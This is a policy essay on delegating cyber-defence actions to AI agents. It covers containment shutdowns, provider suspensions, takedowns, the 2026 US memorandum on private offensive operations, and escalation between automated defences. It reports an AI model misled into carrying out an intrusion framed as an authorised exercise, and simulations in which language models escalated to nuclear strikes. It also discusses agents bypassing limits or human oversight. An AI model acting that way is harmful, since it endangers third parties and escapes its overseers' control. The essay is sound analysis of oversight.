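Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network and told a control-room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the US Senate that staff began the shutdown at 5:55 and finished in about 15 minutes. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and filling stations ran out of petrol. Blount authorised a ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the US government later recovered.

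Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the systems that run the pipeline, so the shutdown may have been unnecessary. The supervisor couldn't have known that at 5:55. Deciding in five minutes instead of an hour would have changed little, but a quick way to check whether the attackers had crossed from the office network might have saved days of downtime.

In April 2025, attackers broke into two British retailers, Marks and Spencer and the Co-op. Marks and Spencer took some processes offline, but the attackers still encrypted servers. The company took no online orders from 25 April until 10 June, and estimated the damage at about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. The Co-op shut down parts of its own systems, and people who said they were the attackers told the BBC that it did so before they could encrypt anything. Its shelves still went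 empty, and it put the cost for the first half of the year at £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit.

Disconnecting its systems early may have saved the Co-op more than £200 million, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The attackers' account supports early containment, but it comes from criminals. The comparison with Marks and Spencer is also imperfect, because Marks and Spencer had a large online clothing business to lose, while the Co-op sells mostly food in shops. Disconnecting also came too late to protect the Co-op's data, because the attackers had already copied the personal details of all 6.5 million members.

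Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025. Production stopped at its factories in several countries, and the company began a phased restart on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyberattacks by their economic damage, estimated that the incident cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers and dealers with no say in the shutdown. A commander who counts only the company's own losses when setting limits will underestimate the cost of an outage and make the limits too generous. The £1.9 billion estimate combines the damage from the attack with the damage from the shutdown, and nobody has measured what would have happened if the systems had stayed on.

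The European Commission was attacked in 2026 with the help of an AI tool. It detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It took several applications offline, which its spokesman called a "protective and preventive measure" (Cameron, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted around ten days and that an EU official identified the tool as ARTEX, one of the frameworks in CISA's alert.

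Neither Xinhua nor Cameron reports who ordered the takedown or when. If the takedown came before 26 October, the Commission accepted an outage on suspicion alone, as Colonial did. But the Commission took down only selected applications and kept the rest running. An organisation can do this only if it has divided its systems beforehand, which is one reason CISA's alert also recommends segmenting networks.

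### One faulty update on 8.5 million machines

Security software can cause an outage on this scale with no attacker involved. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon security software that crashed Windows computers around the world. The crash was not caused by a decision by an AI system. The update was a file of detection settings that made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, and reading past the end of the list crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had a program to check such files before release, but a bug in that program let this one through.

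CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Many of them crashed again on every restart before they could download a correction, so withdrawing the file did not repair them. Someone had to start each of these machines in a special mode, often in person, and delete the file. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. The analytics company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and lawsuits followed.

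A vendor that runs a defensive agent for many customers could make a mistake with similar reach. Suppose the agent learns to treat a popular backup program as ransomware. If each customer sets a cap of five laptops per incident, the caps limit the damage at each company but still allow 100,000 laptops to be wrongly isolated across 20,000 customers in the same hour.

The vendor can reduce the risk by releasing changes in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage. If the faulty file had gone to 1% of the machines first and the company had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The same precaution should apply to a new model or detection rule in an agent, even though it delays protection against new attacks for the other 99%.

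### Whether reversible actions are safe to delegate

Much of the case for letting an agent act alone depends on its actions being reversible, but reversing a command does not always reverse its consequences. If the agent isolates an office laptop by mistake, staff can reconnect it and little is lost. If it isolates a screen that shows patients' heart rhythms, a nurse may miss a cardiac arrest, even if the screen is blank for only five minutes. Both actions would count as a "write" under Zeltser's test alone.

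Some evidence suggests that even small delays in hospitals matter. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019), in *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, studied US hospitals that had suffered data breaches. Over the following three years, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's activity, and the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspect that new security measures slowed staff down, though they can't establish from their data that those measures caused the deaths.

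A hospital can't simply rule out disconnection, because ransomware also harms patients. On 14 May 2021, Ireland's public health service switched off all its IT systems to stop an attack. Staff went back to paper, and hospitals cancelled appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key six days later, but restoring nearly all the systems took until September. The service had good reason to act quickly, but a shutdown followed by a four-month recovery is hard to describe as reversible.

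In industrial plants, the harm from isolating a system may depend on whether the outage exceeds a certain length. Suppose a controller can run a production line for ten minutes without contact from its server, and then stops the line to keep it safe. A shorter isolation costs almost nothing, but a longer one forces a restart that costs £500,000. If staff reverse mistakes within ten minutes 90% of the time, each wrong isolation costs £50,000 on average. A commander who looked only at the usual reversal time would miss nearly all of that cost.

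In both settings, narrower actions are often better than full isolation. Microsoft's partial block for critical servers is one example. A plant could similarly block remote logins to a controller but allow the signals that keep the production line running. Narrower actions stop less of the attack, however, because an intruder may be able to misuse the permitted traffic.

Actions that are harmless one at a time can add up to a shutdown. Suppose a company has four servers that check logins and needs two of them at busy hours. Isolating two has no effect, but isolating a third stops people across the company from logging in, possibly including the analysts who would reconnect it. An agent limited to isolating one server per incident could still cause this over three incidents, and so could three security products that each isolate one server.

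The company therefore needs a minimum that must stay running, such as "at least two login servers at all times", as well as a limit on the number of actions. It also needs a shared count that every agent and product has to check before acting. If a product can't check the count, the company can exclude the last two login servers from that product's automatic actions, accepting that the response to an intruder who reaches them will have to wait for a person.

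## Taking down a service, one's own or an attacker's

A company that isolates its own login servers mostly disrupts its own staff, but taking down a service can affect people who have never dealt with whoever ordered it. In the ransomware example, the clerk's laptop contacted an unfamiliar server. If that server sends the attackers' commands, shutting it down could protect hundreds of companies. But the server may belong to a florist whose website the attackers also broke into.

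### Who has the right to switch it off

An organisation can switch off its own service, subject to its contracts and any legal duty to keep it running. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the page where an insurer's customers upload documents. The security team and the manager of the customer website should agree beforehand when the team may close the site. If only 5% of visitors use the upload page, closing that page alone keeps the site open for the rest. The insurer could reasonably authorise a defensive agent to close that one page, provided it has built the site so that the page can close separately.

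A provider, such as a hosting company or cloud service, can suspend a customer without breaking into anything, because it controls the machines and its contract normally allows suspension. The customer may be the attacker or another victim like the florist.

Neither kind of authority covers infrastructure that someone else owns and runs. Being attacked does not give a company general permission to enter the attacker's server. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) calls this law the main legal obstacle to offensive operations by private companies. A company's commander can't authorise a defensive agent to disable the attacker's server, because the company does not have that authority itself.

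### When a provider's software suspends customers

Large providers have too many customers for staff to check each one, so software has to do much of the checking. Suppose a provider has a million customers and 1,000 of them run malicious services. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. If every flag led to a suspension, the provider would cut off 950 malicious customers and 4,995 innocent ones, so about five suspensions in six would be mistakes. To limit the mistakes to about 100, the detector would have to wrongly flag only 0.01% of innocent customers.

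Counting customers also understates the damage, because some of them have customers of their own. Suspending a firm that runs websites for 2,000 shops takes all 2,000 offline. A provider could let its software restrict small accounts and refer large ones to a person. It could also start with a milder step than suspension, such as blocking outgoing traffic from only the suspicious server.

The software should leave the customer's data in place, whatever else it does. In May 2024, Google Cloud's software deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Nobody suspected UniSuper of wrongdoing. Google's staff had left a setting blank when they created the service, which gave it a fixed term, and the software deleted it without warning when the term ended. Members could not use their online accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because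 it had kept backups with another provider, which a small business may not have.

### From identification to review

Taking down infrastructure that belongs to someone else is slower because it involves more people. Investigators first establish whether the server is part of the attack, who owns it and who else uses it. One internet address can serve hundreds of websites, and cloud companies reassign addresses, so an address an attacker used yesterday may belong to a clinic today. An attacker who expects an automatic takedown can also make the malware contact an innocent company's server. AI agents can trace these connections much faster than people, but a person should confirm the result from a separate source, such as the hosting company's records, shortly before acting.

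Cooper and Chertoff explain that US law enforcement agencies have usually taken down botnets (networks of infected machines under one attacker's control) with a court's authorisation, in coordination with foreign partners, or both. Companies have also gone to court to get control of domain names. A court order protects bystanders only as far as it specifies which systems the operation may touch, what it may do to them and for how long.

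The method defenders use determines who is affected. They can redirect a domain name to a server they control, which affects everyone who uses that domain. They can have the hosting company disconnect a server, which affects everyone with a website on it. Or they can remove the malware by sending a command that runs on the victims' own infected computers.

Third parties usually hear about a takedown only afterwards, because a warning would give the attackers time to move. Since third parties can't object beforehand, whoever runs the operation needs to give them a contact who can restore a wrongly blocked service within hours.

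A review of a takedown should count the bystanders affected and check whether the attackers came back. In May 2025, Microsoft used a US court order to seize or block about 2,300 domains behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords. The company had found Lumma on more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. By July, the security company Trend Micro was seeing Lumma's activity return almost to its earlier level. A brief disruption may still be worthwhile, but it justifies less harm to bystanders than a permanent one would.

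### Why mistakes fall on bystanders

Microsoft's seizure of domains from No-IP went badly wrong. No-IP gives fixed names to computers whose internet addresses keep changing, such as home security cameras. Criminals also used it to control malware. In June 2014, a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains without first hearing from No-IP. Microsoft planned to block the more than 18,000 names it had listed as malicious under those domains and let all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the load.

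No-IP said that about 4 million names went offline, and that only about 2,000 of the names Microsoft had listed as malicious were still active. Microsoft blamed the outage on a technical error, returned the domains within days and accepted in a settlement that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

Better servers would have prevented most, but not all, of this damage. If the filter had wrongly blocked 1% of the legitimate names, it would have cut off about 40,000, more than twice the number on Microsoft's list. Most errors in a shared service affect bystanders because they far outnumber the targets.

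The FBI had a much narrower approval in 2021. Attackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left web shells on many servers. On 9 April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI, for 14 days, to copy specified web shells as evidence and delete them. The FBI sent each server a command that named the exact file to delete, and removed the shells from hundreds of servers. It did not ask the owners first, but tried to notify them afterwards by email or through their internet providers. It did not patch the flaws or look for other malware, so the servers could still be vulnerable or infected.

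In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced a similar operation against a botnet built with PlugX, malware used by hackers working for the Chinese government. Sekoia, a French security company, had taken over an internet address that infected computers kept contacting, and had found that the malware could delete itself on command. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, that let the FBI delete PlugX from computers in the US. The FBI tested the command for side effects, removed the malware from about 4,258 computers, and notified their owners through internet providers. An error rate of 1% would have damaged about 43 computers, compared with 40,000 names affected at the same rate at No-IP.

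In both FBI operations, people chose the command before the court approved it, and software then repeated that command. The operations are good precedents for running one fixed action on thousands of machines, but weak precedents for using an agent that chooses its own actions.

### The presidential memorandum of August 2026

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It gives companies a larger role in such operations by setting up a program in which vetted US companies, under federal control, may act against foreign criminal groups. The program covers surveillance operations, in which a company secretly enters a system without the owner's permission to collect information, and effects operations, in which it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data.

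Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, run the program. They must review every operation and give written approval and direction before a company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) treats this as a hard limit, but Cooper and Chertoff point out that the text leaves open whether someone more senior could approve one.

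Companies must pass checks on their technical skill, past operations, premises and staff, and the government must evaluate them at least once a year. The two departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The minimum bond is small compared with the harm a bad takedown can do. It would come to 25 cents for each of the 4 million No-IP names, and the memorandum does not set the money aside for bystanders.

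It is less clear who will carry out the operations. Mayer Brown notes that the directors may approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that officials will do the hacking while companies supply tools and propose targets. But more of the text suggests that companies will do the hacking themselves. The program exists to authorise companies "to conduct" operations, and a company that finds it has gone beyond its approval must stop and notify the government.

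The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures, and they can approve only operations that comply with them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 15 October, in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, that the administration was still laying the groundwork and that payment and protections for companies were unresolved. Some of the procedures may never become public, since the memorandum has a classified annex.

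### One signature for thousands of steps

The directors are approvers of operations, because none starts without their signature. But the loop, as defined earlier, covers a single action by the agent, and one operation may contain thousands. For those actions the directors are commanders, so the program combines approval of each operation with public command over how companies carry it out.

The memorandum does not mention AI agents, but companies will probably want to use them. One objective of the FBI's cyber strategy is to adopt AI to scale the bureau's own operations. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps in one operation. At five minutes a step, one approver would need about 417 hours, more than ten working weeks, to review them all. If nobody reviews the steps and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going outside the approval, the agent will exceed its limits five times on average. If the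 errors are independent, the chance that it never exceeds them is below 1%.

One written approval can still cover that many steps if it leaves the agent little to decide:

| Wording of the approval | What the agent still chooses | Is one signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file at this path on these 40 servers | The order and timing | Yes |
| Disable up to ten more servers at this hosting company within 48 hours if they carry the group's digital certificate | Which servers | Yes, if software enforces the limits and a person can stop the agent |
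| Disrupt the group's infrastructure | The targets, the methods and the side effects | No |

The 2021 web-shell warrant resembles the top row. Criminals move their servers, so a fixed list may be out of date within hours, which makes the middle row a reasonable compromise. The tools should block connections to anything outside the approved class. That would keep an agent from acting on an unapproved target, but it would not help if the directors had approved the wrong server.

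Companies have their own reason to want precise wording. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), written five months before the memorandum, advised them to get explicit instructions for every aspect of an operation, to show that the government directs each step. Cooper and Chertoff warn that if an agent bypasses its limits or human oversight, it would be operating outside government supervision, and the company could be liable.

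The rule on stopping also has a weakness. It applies when the company discovers that it has gone too far, so the government would depend on the company to report a mistake that might make it lose its bond. Officials could reduce this problem by receiving the agent's log directly as the operation runs and having their own means of halting the operation.

The memorandum also directs the program to use automation wherever appropriate to streamline its work. Software could usefully check whether a proposed target is in the US or whether another agency is already watching it. But if one AI system drafts the proposals and another recommends approval, the directors may sign them as carelessly as the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code.

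### Arguments over the program

Supporters first cite the scale of cyber-enabled crime, which the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* puts at more than $20.8 billion in losses reported by US consumers in 2025. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies can add speed and scale against ransomware groups and scam compounds, and that officials already have little capacity to spare. It proposes starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This seems a sensible first step, since a wrongly seized wallet could at least be returned.

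Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* adds that courts probably can't approve operations quickly enough or with enough technical expertise. But in the law firm's own example, a Virginia court authorised a technology company to disrupt the TrickBot botnet in 2020. Steptoe credits the operation, in which US Cyber Command took part, with eliminating 94% of the botnet's servers, so the court's involvement evidently did not prevent a large takedown. No-IP is a better example of the lack of expertise, since the judge approved a plan for which Microsoft had not provided enough server capacity.

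Critics doubt that the program will be fast. On a panel summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the institute's Nicholas Leiserson said that companies given more freedom are more likely to disrupt a government investigation, for example just before an indictment. Checking each operation with other agencies prevents this, he said, but uses up the time the companies were supposed to save. He wants both more operations and proper coordination, and can't see how the memorandum provides them.

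The most time-consuming check may be whether a group is criminal. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the line between criminal hackers and the government is difficult to draw in Russia. CSIS thinks this check could take months of intelligence work, by which time the opportunity to act may have passed. It proposes that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share the intelligence with companies. The list would set a limit in advance and settle whether a group is criminal before anyone proposed an operation.

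The memorandum excludes as targets only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and it presumes that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS also reads it as forbidding action against groups associated with a state, which is stricter than the text. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate groups are wholly state-run and intelligence can prove this for only four. The other six would be among the 96 permitted targets, or one in 16, and acting against any of them would risk retaliation.

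Jason Kikta of the software company Automox, another member of the panel, thinks the government has attribution backwards, because companies are not better than the National Security Agency at working out who is behind an attack. He is probably right in general, but a company may have seen an intrusion on its customers' machines that no agency has seen. It could therefore still be the right party to propose a target, with the government deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

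The companies best able to help may also stay away. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the panel that companies would be "buying a lot of risk without much protection." They would have no discretion in following the government's directions, and the government can't shield them from foreign law. They might even lose some powers, because certain laws let providers protect their own networks only when they act for themselves. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, published in October, Bailey (2026) predicted that executives of companies able to act at scale would be unlikely to take on such ill-defined risks. That would leave more of the work to specialist contractors, which Cooper and Chertoff already consider more likely to participate. These contractors may be very good at breaking into servers, but they don't control the cloud services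 and networks where a takedown often requires no break-in.

### Leaving providers to act on what they control

Baldoni (2026) observes in *Fighting AI with AI* that a company hosting an AI agent may be able to monitor, restrict or stop it when a government can't. Roberto Baldoni, who was the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, wrote the article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He proposes that governments define beforehand when providers may intervene, and let them take narrow, reversible measures on systems the providers control, such as revoking access, isolating resources, suspending an agent or putting a system into a safe mode. Public authorities would take the lead on anything beyond those limits, and entering an adversary's or a third country's infrastructure would always require a government's authorisation.

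Baldoni considers this consistent with the memorandum, since both keep authority public while using private capabilities. But the memorandum requires an official to approve each operation on somebody else's system, while Baldoni's rule has officials act as commanders and lets the provider act without approval for each measure. The provider can then respond in seconds, which is almost certainly impossible under the memorandum's procedure.

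His example is Microsoft's help to Ukraine in 2022. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, the company detected destructive malware on Ukrainian networks, warned the government and sent new protections through its Defender software. Microsoft did all this with a product it already controlled. The case is good evidence that a provider can defend a country quickly without entering the attacker's systems, but it doesn't show how well providers would judge which customers to suspend.

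"Narrow" and "reversible" need firmer definitions before software can apply them. Suspending one cloud account could disrupt appointments at 50 hospitals, even though the suspension may look narrow and reversible to the provider. A government that adopted the rule could cap the number of people a measure may affect without approval, make each suspension expire after a few hours unless a person renews it, and give the customer a quick way to contest it.

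The rule also has little effect when the attacker uses a provider that refuses to cooperate, or runs an AI model on their own hardware. If the server that contacted the clerk's laptop is at an ordinary hosting company, the company can block the server's outgoing traffic within minutes, keep the disk as evidence and leave the florist's website online. If the attackers then move to a host that ignores complaints, the victim can block the new address on its own network, but must wait for a public authority to disable that server.

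## Responses that can widen a conflict between states

While a victim waits for a public authority to disable a server abroad, officials have time to ask who owns the server and how the country hosting it will react. A government gives up that time if it lets a defensive agent disable foreign servers without human approval. The government may regard the action as defence, but the other state will respond to what it sees on its own networks.

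### How a defensive act becomes a conflict

In February 1998, while the US was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and their mentor in Israel. An AI agent that struck back could have disabled machines in the Emirates if it targeted the apparent source, or attacked Iraq if it acted on the officials' suspicion.

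Attackers also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. An agent can compare such traces faster than a person can, but it will also reach the wrong answer faster if they are forged. Even an agent that identified the right party 95% of the time would, if it took 40 actions abroad each year, act against the wrong party twice a year on average.

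A responding state may also route its operation through countries outside the dispute, or find its target there. When US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, some of the material was on servers in other countries, and US officials argued over whether to warn those governments first. A government that discovers a foreign military operation on its territory may object even if it has no sympathy for the target.

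The effects of a response can also spread to other states. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both worms used. It generated so much traffic while scanning for more machines that it disrupted the US Navy's internal network and Air Canada's check-in desks. If a foreign government had released Welchia to protect its own citizens, Canada would have had good reason to complain.

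Defence can also look like attack to the state on the receiving end. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that states enter each other's networks partly to learn what threatens their own, but a state that finds an intruder can't rule out preparations for an attack. Even an AI model carrying out an attack may misclassify it as defence. Burak Oktenli writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that a state-linked group got an AI model to treat an intrusion as an authorised defensive exercise in 2025. The model then carried out most of the intrusion, which targeted roughly 30 organisations. A foreign defender sees only the incoming commands, so it has even less evidence of the sender's intent.

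### Two automated defences answer each other

Suppose Countries A and B have each authorised a defensive agent to disable foreign servers that attack important national systems. Each agent takes 40 seconds to analyse an event and respond.

| Time | Event | What the agents conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | Criminals use a hijacked server at B's state telephone company to attack A's electricity operator | A's agent attributes the attack to B |
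| 2:00:40 | A's agent disables the server, which also carries data for B's railways | B's agent detects a foreign attack on the railways |
| 2:01:20 | B's agent disables the machine that sent the command, which A rents in a third country, C | A's agent detects an attack on its defences |
| 2:02:00 | A's agent disables three more of the telephone company's servers, and calls fail near the border | B's agent detects an attack on communications |
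| 2:10:00 | A duty officer in A reaches a minister | Each agent has classified the other state as the attacker |

By 2:10 the agents have had time to take 15 actions. Neither has exceeded its authority, and the criminals who started the exchange may have left.

A rule of proportionate response would not necessarily limit the harm. Suppose each agent tries to answer with equal force but overestimates the harm it has suffered by 20%. Each action then does 1.2 times as much harm as the one before, and the fifteenth does almost 13 times as much as the first. If each agent made the same overestimate but answered with a third less force than it thought it had received, each action would do about 0.8 times as much harm as the one before, and the fifteenth would do only about 4% as much as the first. Whether the harm grows or shrinks depends on how far each side misjudges the harm it has suffered,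 which the other side cannot observe.

B's first response also strengthens A's mistaken belief that B was behind the attack. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn of systems that confirm decisions with their own outputs instead of checking them against outside evidence. They expect escalation to be more likely when actions rest on incomplete data or data validated in this circular way. A's agent needs a rule against treating reactions to its own actions as evidence about the original attacker.

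Either country could have ended the exchange on its own. If B's agent had had authority only over B's networks, it could have moved the railway data to another server and reported the incident, and A's agent would have had nothing to respond to. If each agent had been limited to one action abroad per incident, the exchange would have stopped after two actions, provided the software classified the later events as part of the same incident.

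A's agent could also have blocked the hijacked server's traffic at the electricity operator's firewall. This would have stopped the attack from that address without affecting the railways. The criminals could then have switched to another server, but they could also have done that after A's agent disabled the first one.

### Who may authorise a US cyber operation

US presidents have set the approval rules largely through classified directives. Barack Obama signed one of these, Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), in October 2012. It became public in June 2013, when The Guardian published the text leaked by Edward Snowden, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*.

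PPD-20 distinguished ordinary network defence from "defensive cyber effects operations", which disrupt or manipulate systems outside the government's networks to stop an attack or an imminent threat. Any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences" needed the president's specific approval. Those consequences included deaths, serious damage to property, harm to foreign relations and significant retaliation against the US. Officials therefore had to predict how the other side would respond before deciding who could approve the operation. In an emergency, the head of a department with the right authority could act without waiting for the president.

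Approval of offensive cyber operations required consensus among departments that included Defense and State, according to a public account cited in Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*. Critics said the process delayed operations needlessly, while supporters valued it as a way to consider the repercussions of an attack, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. Both were probably right, since diplomats can identify unexpected consequences but need time to review the plan.

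President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in August 2018, a few months after US Cyber Command became a unified combatant command, as Borghard and Lonergan noted at the time. The text remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. CyberScoop said it gave the Pentagon and Cyber Command unprecedented power to authorise operations without White House approval.

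Congress had also asked for faster action. In a letter published by WisPolitics, lawmakers urged President Biden to keep NSPM-13 and recalled that a law passed in August 2018 gave specific authority for "active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. But Congress had to wait more than 17 months to see the memorandum. After reading it, Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman, said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place, according to MeriTalk. His statement is useful evidence from outside the administration, though the public can't check it.

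The Biden administration reviewed the policy in 2022. CyberScoop reported on a deal, which Biden had not yet signed, that would give the State Department authority to monitor the Pentagon's cyber operations. Lawfare describes Biden's changes as refining NSPM-13, so they did not restore the earlier system of consensus.

Two memorandums from 2026 continue the move towards speed. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, covers the use of AI in defence and intelligence, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says it puts fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* says the August memorandum on private companies resembles NSPM-13's review and approval process in many respects.

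Delegating to the secretary of defense removes some people from the chain of approval, but a person still gives the final approval. Letting an AI agent choose foreign targets would go further, and it is unclear from Ney's description whether NSPM-13 permits that. Army Cyber Command's board can decide that an agent is competent to do a task unsupervised, but being competent does not authorize the agent to do it on another country's network.

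### A weapons directive that leaves out cyberspace

Commentators often cite Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 as the rule that keeps people involved in military AI decisions. Annett and Giordano write that it requires human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. Oktenli cites the directive's requirement for human judgement in an argument that also covers autonomous cyber tools.

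The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is narrower than either suggests. The January 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and the 2012 original had a similar exclusion. Even for the weapons it covers, the directive does not require a person to approve every engagement. Designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and commanders may exercise some of that judgment when they decide where and when to deploy a weapon.

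The directive would normally require senior officials to review a drone that could choose and bomb a data centre by itself, once before development and again before fielding. Because of the exclusion, it would not require either review for software that could choose and disable the same data centre, even if the same hospitals would lose their records.

Other rules still apply to the software, including the law of armed conflict and the approval process for cyber operations. The US has also endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers more than weapons but is not legally binding. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each action of a cyber agent, so a commander who wants that has to write it into the agent's limits.

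### Japan's approval committee and NATO's division of authority

Japan has put more of its rules in public law. An act passed in May 2025 allows the police, and in some cases the Self-Defense Forces, to enter and neutralise servers used in serious cyberattacks. An independent committee normally has to approve the action first, but if there is no time, the officials can act and notify the committee afterwards. When the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister in advance.

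This last rule addresses the danger in the example of Countries A and B, because the foreign minister may know that B is about to sign a ceasefire, or that the telephone company's server belongs to a ministry with which Japan is negotiating. But the minister can't be consulted in 40 seconds, so Japan has accepted a slower response abroad to involve someone responsible for its foreign relations.

NATO owns no offensive cyber capabilities. Its members can offer to carry out cyber operations for the alliance while keeping control of their own tools. National commanders retain authority, but other members may share the consequences because the alliance treats an armed attack on one as an attack on all. In 2021 the allies agreed that the cumulative effect of significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. An AI agent that rates each of its actions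 as minor could therefore contribute to a series that the other side regards as an armed attack.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Governments could also use AI to advise on how to respond to another state, and several experiments have tested how language models behave in that role. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a single model controlled all eight fictional countries. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences.

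The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one beginning with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one without a triggering event. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some runs ended in nuclear strikes. No model showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate over time in any scenario. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most erratic. These models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that the problem existed in 2024 than of how a current model would behave.

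In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal.

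At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, but no model ever surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, even when it was losing. In 86% of the games, at least one action was more severe than the model had intended. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline. This is troubling for cyber response, where AI systems are usually involved because deadlines are short.

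Payne's 21 games are too few for firm comparisons between the models, and offering players a series of increasingly severe nuclear options may encourage them to escalate. The games also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The people and models agreed on much of the overall approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the models strongly. That experiment used older models than Payne's, so it can't show how people would have done in Payne's games.

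None of these experiments tested a defensive agent with a short list of permitted technical actions. An agent that can only isolate laptops cannot threaten another country, even if its underlying model is aggressive in a game. The findings matter more if a commander asks a model whether a foreign state is preparing an attack, or gives an agent a broad instruction to "deter further intrusions". A sensible precaution is to let the model list the evidence and possible responses, including doing nothing, but have a person decide how to answer another state before seeing the model's recommendation.

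### Approval for every effect abroad, or delegation

One position is that a person should approve any effect outside the defender's own network. The defender knows, or can find out, which services depend on its own servers, but it rarely knows this about a foreign server. If its agent makes a mistake on its own network, the defender can reverse it and apologise to its users. If the agent disables a foreign server by mistake, the defender may lose the access it needs to restore it, and the other side may respond before it receives an apology.

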